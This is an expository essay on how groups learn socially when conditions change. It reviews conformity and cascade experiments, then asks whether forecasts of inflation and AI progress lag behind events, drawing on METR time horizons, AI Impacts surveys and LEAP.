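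The 300 players, all students at Hokkaido University, earned 30 yen for each correct guess over 60 rounds. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. A "rabbit-search machine" gave a hint that led to correct guesses 67% of the time. Some students could use it for free, and others had to pay 15 yen per use. Some played alone. The rest played in groups of six, and each saw what three of the others had guessed in the previous round. Nobody found out where the rabbit had been, but everyone saw total earnings every five rounds.

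When searching cost money, students in groups searched less than students playing alone, and the gap widened over time. Groups also became more alike in how many members searched, as expected if each was approaching a stable mix of searchers and copiers. This supports the first half of Rogers' argument.

Students in groups earned more on average than students playing alone, contrary to Rogers' model, which predicts equal payoffs. They were no more accurate overall, but those who had to pay for hints spent less on searching and lost little accuracy. Kameda and Nakanishi think groups earned more because people are more flexible than the searchers in Rogers' model, who ignore everyone else. A student who has paid for a weak hint can still go with the group, so searchers also benefit from having others to watch, whereas Rogers' argument requires that they don't.

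The prices of hints complicate this test, however. One hint raised a lone player's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 67%, which was worth about 5 yen. It also helped somewhat in later rounds, but by a rough calculation its total value was about 13 yen, less than its price. Lone players would have earned more by guessing without hints. Some of the groups' advantage may therefore have come from wasting less money on hints.

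### Forty generations of dot-counters

Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, used real people in a version of Rogers' model. They recruited 4,800 Americans online and ran 180 simulated populations, each with 40 members per generation for 40 generations. Participants made one decision for each member, judging whether a picture of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow dots. The correct answer stayed the same for ten generations and then switched.

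A simulated gene determined what each participant saw. Learners saw the dots for one second, which was long enough for them to answer correctly over 95% of the time. Copiers saw only earlier participants' answers. Learners scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while copiers scored 1.69 and 0.09. Population members with higher scores had more offspring, who inherited the gene unless it mutated. Every population began with learners only.

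Morgan and colleagues varied what copiers could see. In two of the five versions, copiers could also pay to look at the dots. The accuracy figures for those versions cover only the copiers who didn't look.

| What copiers saw | Right just after a switch | Right one generation later | Right nine generations later | Fall in copiers' share after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the last generation | 29% | 51% | 70% | 16 points |
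| All 40 answers from the last generation | 11% | 18% | 90% | 46 points |
| All 120 answers from the last three generations | 11% | 15% | 89% | 46 points |
| All 40 answers, with the option to look | 19% | 44% | 93% | 34 points |
| All 120 answers, with the option to look | 21% | 34% | 93% | 36 points |

Copying spread in every version. Just before a switch, copiers made up 67% of the population when they saw one answer and about 74% in the other versions. Under the scoring rule, the switch cut the average score of copiers who saw 40 answers from about 1.53 to 0.27, and that of copiers who saw one answer from about 1.21 to 0.55. Learners stayed at about 0.95. Seeing more answers therefore made copiers more accurate in stable periods but left them with lower scores after a change.

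Conformity explains much of the difference. When copiers saw 40 answers, about a third of the population was right just after a switch, and most of those were learners. Copiers in the next generation would have been right about a third of the time if each had followed one random person, but they were right only 18% of the time because most sided with the majority. When copiers saw one answer, about half the population was right just after a switch, and so were about half of the next generation's copiers.

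Once the right answer had become the majority answer, conformity sped up the recovery. Among copiers who saw 40 answers, accuracy rose from 18% to 68% in one generation. This resembles the slow start and quick switch in Lévy and colleagues' model of a large population. But the simulated selection also contributed to the recovery by replacing unsuccessful copiers with learners within a generation or two, which is faster than real groups replace their members.

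Recovery was slower when copiers saw three generations of answers. Two generations after a switch, only 31% of these copiers were right. They gave the oldest answers about 83% as much weight as the latest ones, although the oldest were the most likely to be out of date.

### Conformists, contrarians and people who checked

Most participants were strongly conformist. Morgan and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and estimated that a typical copier would answer "blue" about 92% of the time if 60% of the last generation had answered "blue". These participants knew that the correct answer could change, but not when or how often.

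Copiers who saw a single answer chose the other one 14% of the time, even though nobody had told them that the correct answer could change. About 40% of participants never went against what they saw, while around 5% did so more often than not. Going against others usually lowered a person's own pay, but it kept both answers in use. When copiers saw one answer, about 22% of the previous generation held the answer that became correct at a switch. If copiers had always copied faithfully, 22% of them would have been right, but 29% of them were right.

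In the economic models, this kind of steady variety can stop a population from getting stuck. Morgan and colleagues suggest that contrariness may have evolved because it benefits groups. Their experiment shows a benefit but can't show why people behave this way. Earlier researchers usually attributed such behaviour to distrust of the experiment or lack of effort.

The option to look at the dots tests a form of critical social learning in which people copy first and check afterwards. Looking deducted 0.15 points, and a right answer earned one point. Someone who looked could expect about 0.80 points.

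Hardly anyone looked in the first generation after a switch, because the previous generation's answers still agreed with one another. One generation later, copiers who could see 40 answers looked about 25% of the time. Those who didn't look were right only 44% of the time, so most would have gained by looking. About 40% of participants never looked, and 10% looked more than half the time.

Even this limited checking helped people who didn't check. One generation after a switch, 44% of them were right, compared with 18% when nobody could check. The theory's main claim therefore holds up. But participants never learned whether an answer had been correct, so the only sign of a change was disagreement among their predecessors, which took a generation to appear.

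### Moving to a new place, or a change for everyone

A person who moves to a new region can learn from neighbours who already know what works there. If conditions change for everyone at once, the neighbours don't know what works either. Theorists therefore expect people to copy more and conform more after a move than after a change that affects everyone.

Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, studied social learning with a farming game. In each of 100 rounds, 200 people in groups of four each chose one of four crops. The groups farmed on opposite sides of a river, where different crops did best. Each player crossed the river every 20 rounds, and the best crops on both sides could change after every 25 rounds. Players saw their own last harvest. They could also look up what the others in their group had planted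 and how long each had been on that side of the river. Another 37 people played alone.

The results fit the theory. In the fitted model, the choices of others had a weight of about 0.55 in players' decisions just after a move. This weight halved within about five rounds and eventually fell below 0.2. Players copied less after a general change than after a move, and they were no longer clearly conformist. Copying less was sensible because 31% of group members were planting the best crop in the first five rounds after a general change, compared with 53% after a move and the 25% expected from random choice.

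Players were slower to adjust their preference for the choices of people who had been in the region longer. They favoured these choices about as much after a general change as after a move, even though experience in a region is a sign of knowledge only while conditions there stay the same.

Players were told when they had moved and when a general change might have occurred. The experiment therefore shows that people respond sensibly when they know the kind of change, but it does not show that they can identify the kind of change themselves.

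### When larger groups get stuck

How quickly larger groups recover from a change, compared with smaller ones, depends on how hard the task is. In *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland had 699 people play an online gambling game, alone or in groups, in which the best option changed partway through. In a moderately difficult version, groups did better than lone players for most of the time before the change, worse just after it (rounds 42 to 45), and better again by the end. Larger groups were more likely to stay with the outdated option.

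In an easy version of the task, larger groups did better after the change. In the hardest version, group size made little difference. Toyokawa and colleagues estimated how strongly people favoured the majority, on a scale where 1 means copying each option in proportion to its popularity. The average was 1.65 in the easy version and 3.00 in the moderate one. People in larger groups also relied more on others. The danger seems greatest when a task is hard enough to make people conform but easy enough for a group to settle on one option.

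Conformity may not be the only cause of slow recovery. *Conformity and Group Performance* describes an earlier experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues, in which groups of three shared a computer and had to agree on every choice. The groups did better than the average individual under stable conditions but recovered more slowly from a change. Lejarraga and colleagues attributed this to groups' better memory, which fits the theory's tradeoff between long and short memories. *Conformity and Group Performance* proposes conformity as an alternative explanation.

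### Following what is gaining popularity

A new and better option starts out unpopular, so anyone who only follows the majority will miss it. But the share of people choosing it may be growing, and that growth can be a useful sign of change, as in Lévy and colleagues' model.

Toelch, Bruce and colleagues (2010), in *Humans copy rapidly increasing choices in a multiarmed bandit problem*, tested whether people copy choices that are quickly becoming more common. Their 23 participants chose among three decks of cards, one of which paid more than the others. The best deck changed every five rounds on average, and participants knew this. After playing 60 rounds alone, they saw which decks 20 earlier players had chosen in two successive rounds. They made a choice each time without learning what they had won.

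In the first of the two rounds, participants chose the most popular deck 66% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. They also responded to trends. Under the fitted model, a participant who had chosen the most popular deck had a 12% chance of switching if nobody else's choices changed. The chance was 98% if that deck lost two followers and the participant's next choice gained four. When two decks were equally popular, five of the 23 participants reliably chose the one that was gaining followers.

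Morgan and colleagues found the same behaviour in a much larger sample. Among copiers who could compare three generations of answers, a typical participant normally went against the overall majority about 4% of the time. Two generations after a switch, the rate rose to 22%. When copiers saw only the latest generation, it rose to just 7%.

Following a trend works only if someone contributing to it has fresh information. In Toelch and colleagues' game, the earlier players had seen their own winnings, and in Morgan and colleagues' populations, some members had seen the dots. If most of a trend's followers are copying one another, its growth is much weaker evidence of whether the state has changed.

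### What people tell their successors

When conditions change, advice about what to aim for may remain useful even after advice about what to do goes out of date. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, tested whether groups adjust their advice to account for this. The 1,093 participants played a fishing game in 12 chains of six generations, with about 15 people per generation. They chose a bait, saw which fish it caught, and could then edit the advice they had received before it went to the next generation.

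Some fish were always more valuable than others. In half the chains, each bait tended to catch the same fish in every generation. In the other half, the baits swapped fish between generations. Participants didn't know about these swaps, and they had no reliable information about which fish were valuable except the advice. The experimenters were more likely to pass on messages from people who had chosen good baits.

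In the final generation of the stable chains, 95.5% of messages mentioned a bait and 23.6% mentioned a fish. In the changing chains, 78.7% mentioned a fish. Changing conditions therefore led to more advice about goals. This happened because the experimenters selected successful people's messages, not because anyone had set out to adapt to the changes.

Contrary to the prediction, 79.8% of final messages in the changing chains also mentioned a bait. In most of these, participants explained which bait caught which fish instead of just recommending a bait. That information was often out of date by the next generation, and performance improved over the generations only in the stable chains.

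This result is relevant to the model of firms that remember what they did but not why. Passing on reasons can help successors adapt, but only if the reasons still hold after the change. In this experiment, the value of each fish stayed the same while the facts about bait changed.

### The missing test of the cascade model

No one appears to have published a laboratory test of the sequential cascade model with a switching state. Moscarini and colleagues' prediction that cascades end without any news therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence.

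Dalmia (2009), in *Social Learning in the Laboratory*, proposed such a test as a master's student. Participants would take turns drawing a ball from a hidden urn and publicly guessing which of two urns it came from. The urn could switch between turns. The experiment would compare a fixed urn, an urn with a switching probability low enough for cascades to form, and an urn with a switching probability too high for cascades.

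Each session was to have only ten people, which would limit the choice of ε. With signals that are 70% accurate, up to 26 people can copy in one cascade when ε is 0.01, so ten people would be too few to see it fade. When ε is 0.05, at most five can copy, so ten people would be enough.

The closest experiment is by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*. They had 144 students, in groups of nine, guess a two-valued state in each of two periods. In the first period, each student got a private signal that was 70% accurate. Before the second guess, each student chose between getting a new private signal and seeing the others' first guesses. The state switched between the two periods with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9, and the students knew the probability.

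| Switching probability (ε) | Accuracy of a new private signal | Accuracy of following the first-period majority | Best strategy | How often students used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 82% | look at the guesses and follow the majority | 76% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 58% | get a new signal and follow it | 74% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 18% | look at the guesses and do the opposite | 76% |

Students therefore mostly understood that other people's past choices are less useful when the state is hard to predict. They did well even when the state nearly always switched, the case that produces alternating cascades in the theory.

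Individual students varied widely around the averages. Each student played 48 rounds at ε = 0.4 and 48 at one of the other two values, so the private signal was the better source in half the rounds and others' guesses were better in the other half. Only 21.5% of students always chose the better source. About 19% chose the private signal at least three-quarters of the time, and about 17% chose others' guesses that often. Seventeen students chose the same source in all 96 rounds, although they saw full results after each round.

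This experiment tests one part of the cascade model, the claim that evidence from others goes out of date faster when ε is higher. It doesn't test how long cascades last. It had only two periods, everyone acted at once, and students could see either their own new signal or others' guesses, but not both.

### What fixed-state experiments can add

Many experimenters have tested the cascade model with a fixed state. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, summarise two reviews, which found that cascades form but that people follow others only when the gain from doing so is large enough. Such experiments can show how people weigh their own signals against what others did, but not whether people discount old evidence at the right rate, because there is no reason to discount it when the state is fixed.

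March and Ziegelmeyer's own experiment is relevant to how a cascade might end. Some participants watched others guess a fixed state and then received a private signal that was 86% accurate. The people they watched had signals that were only 67% accurate, and a run of identical guesses reflected at most two of those signals. Two 67% signals are weaker than one 86% signal, so the better-informed participants should always have followed their own. But they typically followed the majority when the guesses against their signal outnumbered those in favour by four or more. They would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's guesses.

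Participants with weak signals, by contrast, relied on them too much. In a changing world, relying too little on strong signals would prolong an outdated cascade, because people with strong new evidence would fail to act on it, while relying too much on weak signals would shorten the cascade.

*Fragility of information cascades* reports that participants grew more confident as they saw more people join a cascade. In the theory, cascades in a switching world end because confidence slowly fades, and this growth in confidence could cancel that effect. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, a cascade would never end on its own if people treated each copied action as multiplying the odds by just 1.04.

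On the other hand, March and Ziegelmeyer found that participants were almost equally divided into successful learners, conformists, and dissenters, who relied too much on their own signals. Dissenters would keep bringing new evidence into a long line of copiers. These results suggest opposite effects, so they don't show whether real cascades would last longer or shorter than the model predicts.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

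Participants in most of these experiments knew more about change than people usually do, and the changes were frequent.

| Experiment | How often the state changed | What participants knew about change | What they learned about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kameda and Nakanishi | in 20% of rounds | that there was a small chance | total earnings every five rounds |
| Toelch and colleagues | every five rounds on average | the average rate | nothing while watching others |
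| Morgan and colleagues | every ten generations | that it was possible, except in the one-answer version | nothing |
| Deffner and colleagues | up to every 25 rounds, plus moves | when it might happen | their own harvest each round |
| Duffy and colleagues | with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 | the exact probability | everything after each round |
| Roberts-Gaal and colleagues | every generation or never | nothing | which fish they caught, but not its true value |

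In the theory, lags are longest when changes are rare and people have had time to become complacent. None of these experiments tests that case. Testing a state that changes once in 100 periods would require very long sessions, and participants who have just read instructions about change are unlikely to forget that it can happen. In all six experiments the state also jumps between distinct options, so they provide little evidence about how groups track a number that drifts.

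Participants had little at stake. Morgan and colleagues paid $1 plus a bonus of up to $1, and Duffy and colleagues' students earned about $22 on average. Small payments may increase careless answers, some of which look like contrariness. Participants were also mostly anonymous and had no public position to defend, so they could change their minds more easily than an expert with a reputation could.

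Another difference is delay, since people in these experiments could often check the state within seconds, or at least see how much they were earning. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, studied what happens when results seem hard to predict, though conditions in their experiment didn't change. Participants built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay after seeing photographs of earlier towers. Some believed their pay would depend on how well the tower survived a later stress test, which never took place. These participants copied earlier designs more closely than the others did, and the original designs lasted longer in their chains of participants. If people behave the same way when the state can change, groups should react most slowly when results take longest to arrive.

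## Whether expert forecasts lag behind a changing subject, in economics and AI

Inflation changes over time, and surveys have recorded economists' forecasts of it every quarter for decades. The true figure arrives within a year or so, so we can check whether forecasters as a group lag behind it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced a test that uses only the average forecast and the outcome. If the average forecast reacts too little to news, a rise in it suggests that it should have risen further, so the revision predicts the error that follows.

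### The forecast-revision test

Suppose each forecaster updates as the shopkeeper did when tracking demand, and that all of them use the same gain, G. Write x for the current state, F for the group's average estimate before the latest evidence, and F′ for the average afterwards. Each person's evidence has its own error, but in a large group these errors cancel out, so

F′ = (1 − G)F + Gx.

The average therefore moves by F′ − F = G(x − F), and the error that remains is x − F′ = (1 − G)(x − F). Dividing one by the other gives

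x − F′ = ((1 − G)/G) × (F′ − F).

Forecasts of next year's inflation follow the same rule, except that later shocks also affect the outcome. Nobody could have foreseen those shocks, so they add noise to the relationship without changing the coefficient. A coefficient of zero means that the average forecast absorbs all the news at once, and a coefficient of 1 means that it absorbs half.

For forecasts of US inflation over the coming year, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a coefficient of about 1.2, meaning that when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation typically came in 1.2 points above the new forecast. This implies a gain of about 0.46, so 54% of the effect of a piece of news is still missing from the average forecast after one quarter, 30% after two and 9% after a year. The coefficient is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.5, so any gain between roughly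 0.3 and 0.8 would fit the data. But they found the same kind of delay in other countries and among people who don't forecast for a living.

The same coefficient could also mean that 46% of forecasters catch up completely each quarter and the rest don't look at the news. Forecasters would then update every six to seven months on average. The average forecast changes in the same way in both cases.

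### How an average can lag when nobody copies

The derivation involves no social learning. Suppose a thousand shopkeepers track the same drifting demand, each from their own sales, and never talk to one another. With the drift and noise used earlier, the best gain for each is one half. If demand jumps from 100 to 108, their average estimate goes to 104, then 106, then 107.

Each shopkeeper is right to be cautious, because one good week could be luck. Averaging across a thousand shops cancels out the luck but not the caution, so the average responds too slowly, even though no shopkeeper could have done better with the evidence from their own shop.

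An outsider who saw only the average forecasts could do better than any of the forecasters. The average rose from 100 last week to 104 this week, and with a gain of one half the remaining error equals the revision, so demand must be 108. People could thus remove the lag by paying attention to others, if they extrapolate from the change in the average rather than simply adopt it. The reader of media outlets in Dasaratha and colleagues' example did something similar when she subtracted one group's estimate to remove old news.

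### Individuals who overreact inside an average that underreacts

If forecasters make the best use of their own noisy evidence, a person's revisions shouldn't predict their later errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested this for individual forecasters, and ran the same test on the average forecast, across a range of macroeconomic and financial variables. Individuals typically overreacted, so when they raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it. The average of the same forecasts, however, underreacted.

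The shopkeepers show how both can be true.

| Gain that every shopkeeper uses | Coefficient for the average | Coefficient for one shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (too cautious) | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 (best) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 (too eager) | 0.67 | −0.16 |

At a gain of 0.6, each shopkeeper reacts too strongly to noise, but the average forecast still moves only 60% of the way to the truth. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this overreaction to people's tendency to exaggerate the chance of whatever the latest news has made more likely.

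Later work disputes the explanation and sometimes the finding. Sung (2021), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, derives the same pattern from random errors in taking in new information and remembering old information. Someone who remembers old evidence poorly relies more on the latest evidence, which looks like overreaction. The economist Jeff Fuhrer (2018) found that individuals significantly *under*react in surveys of American and European professionals and of American consumers. Part of the difficulty is that small mistakes distort the test for individuals. If someone types 3.2 instead of 2.3, the typo raises the revision and makes the outcome fall short of the forecast, which looks like overreaction. Such mistakes affect averages much less, which is probably why the evidence that averages lag is more consistent.

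In an earlier draft of his study, Fuhrer also reported that people revise towards the previous survey's central forecast. They may be copying one another, but the shopkeepers would show the same pattern without ever seeing an average. A shopkeeper whose estimate was a point too high because of a lucky week would come down, relative to the others, by half a point on average when new sales figures arrived, or by 0.46 points with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's gain. Revisions towards the centre would suggest that forecasters are looking at one another's forecasts only if they were larger than the gain implies, and even then the forecasters might be making sensible use of other people's information.

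### How fast AI has moved

Inflation goes up and down around a fairly stable level. AI capabilities have mostly gone up, and at a changing rate, so forecasters have to track that rate as well as the level.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

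The speed itself had changed. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth before 2024 at about threefold per year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a clear acceleration on several measures, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 knew that the horizon was one hour but expected the old threefold growth to resume. They would have predicted about six hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR found. (METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

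AI progress has been slower on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who predicted much too little progress in coding and mathematics may have been about right on these tasks.

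### Successive surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have been asking AI specialists since the early 2010s when machines will match or outdo people at most or all work. This is usually called high-level machine intelligence, though definitions vary. The earliest results in the table below come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The other three rows come from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which defined the term more strictly as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

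| When researchers answered | Date by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that it then came 13 years closer in a single year. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the last two rounds, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the release changed how researchers saw progress. A long period of little movement followed by a jump resembles the slow start and quick switch in the population models. But one would also expect this pattern if thousands of people saw the same striking product in the same few months and each drew their own conclusion.

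The dates are also less certain than they look. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that each person supplies only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The wording of the question matters even more. In 2023, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to do every *occupation* at 2116. (In 2022, the date for occupations was 2164.) Two questions with nearly the same content got answers 69 years apart, and the 2023 round drew on authors from six publication venues instead of two, so a 13-year shift could partly reflect who answered and how.

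Survey results also go out of date while people are still quoting them. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) gives 2047 as the median forecast in the most recent large survey. The researchers surveyed had answered in late 2023, so the figure reflected views more than two years old, in a field where one key measure had been growing tenfold per year.

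### Forecasts that someone has scored

Nobody yet knows whether the 2047 forecast was too late, but shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
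| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
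| When AI would solve an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public lagged furthest behind AI progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected it slightly too early, and most of what they predicted within six months took between six and 18. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

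These misses are closer to one error than to several separate ones. FrontierMath, programming and task length all depend on how fast the same few models improve, so a forecaster who misjudged that pace would miss on all three. Progress beat expectations over these eighteen months, so we can't tell from them how well the same people would forecast if progress slowed.

Some of the forecasts in Todd's comparison come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions about AI to the same group of people in repeated waves. In one wave, in August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and think-tank staff. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This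 was far more optimistic than the forecast of 2054 from researchers surveyed nine months earlier, though LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, and it still proved much too slow.

About half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but a reader has disputed whether the experts' answers support those percentages.

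### Forecasts of risk

Estimates of catastrophic risk vary even more. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, answered by the audience at a Harvard event before it began. Because these people chose to attend, they are not a representative sample of any wider group, and the gap is weak evidence about whether researchers' estimates are out of date.

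Some of the disagreement among specialists seems to come from what they have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who still puts the risk at 5%, the 2023 figure, could favour a slowdown for that reason, so the survey doesn't show that risk estimates have risen.

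Nobody can compare these forecasts with an outcome, so the revision test can't be used here, but economists have another test that doesn't need an outcome. If someone makes full use of their information, their probability for a fixed event is a martingale, so their earlier revisions shouldn't predict later ones. A person who goes from 5% to 10% to 15% over successive waves may just have had two pieces of bad news. But if people who revise upward reliably do so again, they are updating too slowly. The test works on individuals but can mislead when applied to averages, because news that reaches people at different times makes the average drift in a predictable direction even when nobody updates too slowly.

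### Three ways to fall behind

A group of experts could lag behind a changing subject because its members update slowly on their own evidence, rely on one another's outdated views, or misjudge how fast the subject changes. The first two causes can produce exactly the same average forecast.

Suppose the members of one panel work alone with a gain of 0.25. The members of a second panel start each wave from the last published average and use their own evidence to form an estimate that is, apart from noise, halfway between that average and the truth. They then report the midpoint between their estimate and the published average. Each panel's average moves a quarter of the way to the truth per wave, so the revision test gives a coefficient of 3 for both. Nobody could tell from the averages alone, however much data they had, which panel was copying.

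On the panel whose members work alone, someone who is one point above the average in one wave will, on average, be 0.75 points above it in the next. On the copying panel, everyone restarts from the same published number, so a member's distance from the average in one wave doesn't predict their distance in the next. In practice, lasting differences of outlook can keep someone above or below the average even on a copying panel. Todd, for example, was more bullish than most on several questions, and would probably have stayed so after reading everyone else's forecasts. Close agreement isn't a reliable sign of copying either, because good shared evidence also brings forecasts together.

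Misjudging the speed of change causes different errors from updating slowly, which makes forecasters wrong even about the present. Someone who knows today's level but expects threefold growth per year when the true rate is tenfold will make forecasts that are too low by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 11 after two.

Misjudging the speed of change can also make frequent updating feel useless. If a quantity rises steadily and a forecaster corrects only for its level, not its trend, the estimate stays (1 − G)/G periods behind, or three periods with a gain G of 0.25. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the signatory Stephanie Chan describes being surprised every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". This kind of lag would produce repeated surprises in one direction, though one person's recollection is weak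 evidence of the cause.

Todd gives a more specific account of his own errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert to the older one, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. If the trends are threefold and tenfold growth a year, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about 5.5-fold, which is too low by a factor of 3.3 after two years of tenfold growth. He also misread benchmark percentages, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. Neither error involves copying other forecasters. Choosing a rate between the two trends was reasonable given the short record, and others with the same record could have made the same mistake independently. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* likewise predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026.

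People can also change their forecasts at the same time without following each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says that the report led many people to expect full automation sooner. One of them was Tom Davidson (2026), who wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He then went through the steps by which AI could speed up its own development and revised his view of each by a different amount, which someone merely following others would have had no reason to do.

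Still, this episode partly resembles the cascade model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders saw METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it, just as Carol saw her neighbours' planting but not their trials. If a hundred commentators shortened their forecasts after reading the report, their agreement would add little evidence beyond METR's own judgement, even if they had all reasoned well.

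### What data could tell them apart

Economists have made the most progress by using records of the same person's forecasts over time. *Information Rigidity* uses each forecaster's monthly forecasts of a fixed event to measure directly how often forecasters update, whereas earlier work inferred this from averages. LEAP's repeated waves could support similar work on AI, once there are enough of them. AI Impacts' surveys are less suitable, because the median can change between rounds when people change their minds, when different people answer, or both.

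To tell whether forecasters misjudge the speed of AI progress or update slowly, researchers would need to ask the same people how capable AI is today, how fast it is improving, and where it will be in a year or two. Most surveys ask only about the future. Researchers could check the answers about the present immediately, and a forecaster who gets those right but the future wrong has misjudged the speed.

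Copying is the hardest to detect, because researchers rarely record which forecasts a person had seen before answering. LEAP's experts have written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, which its researchers have analysed for the mechanisms behind fast and slow progress. One could also search these explanations for appeals to other people's forecasts, but this would find only the influence that experts notice and admit to, and those who cite a survey median may already have held the same view.

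No study of AI forecasts appears to have the data to separate all three explanations. An experiment within an existing panel could fill most of the gap. Before everyone answers the same questions, researchers could randomly show some members the latest average forecast, show others an average from a year earlier, labeled with its date, and show the rest nothing. If members who saw the old average gave forecasts closer to it than those who saw nothing, they would be giving weight to outdated views, and later outcomes would show whether they gave them too much. If members who saw nothing lagged as far behind as the others, copying during the survey could not be the main cause.
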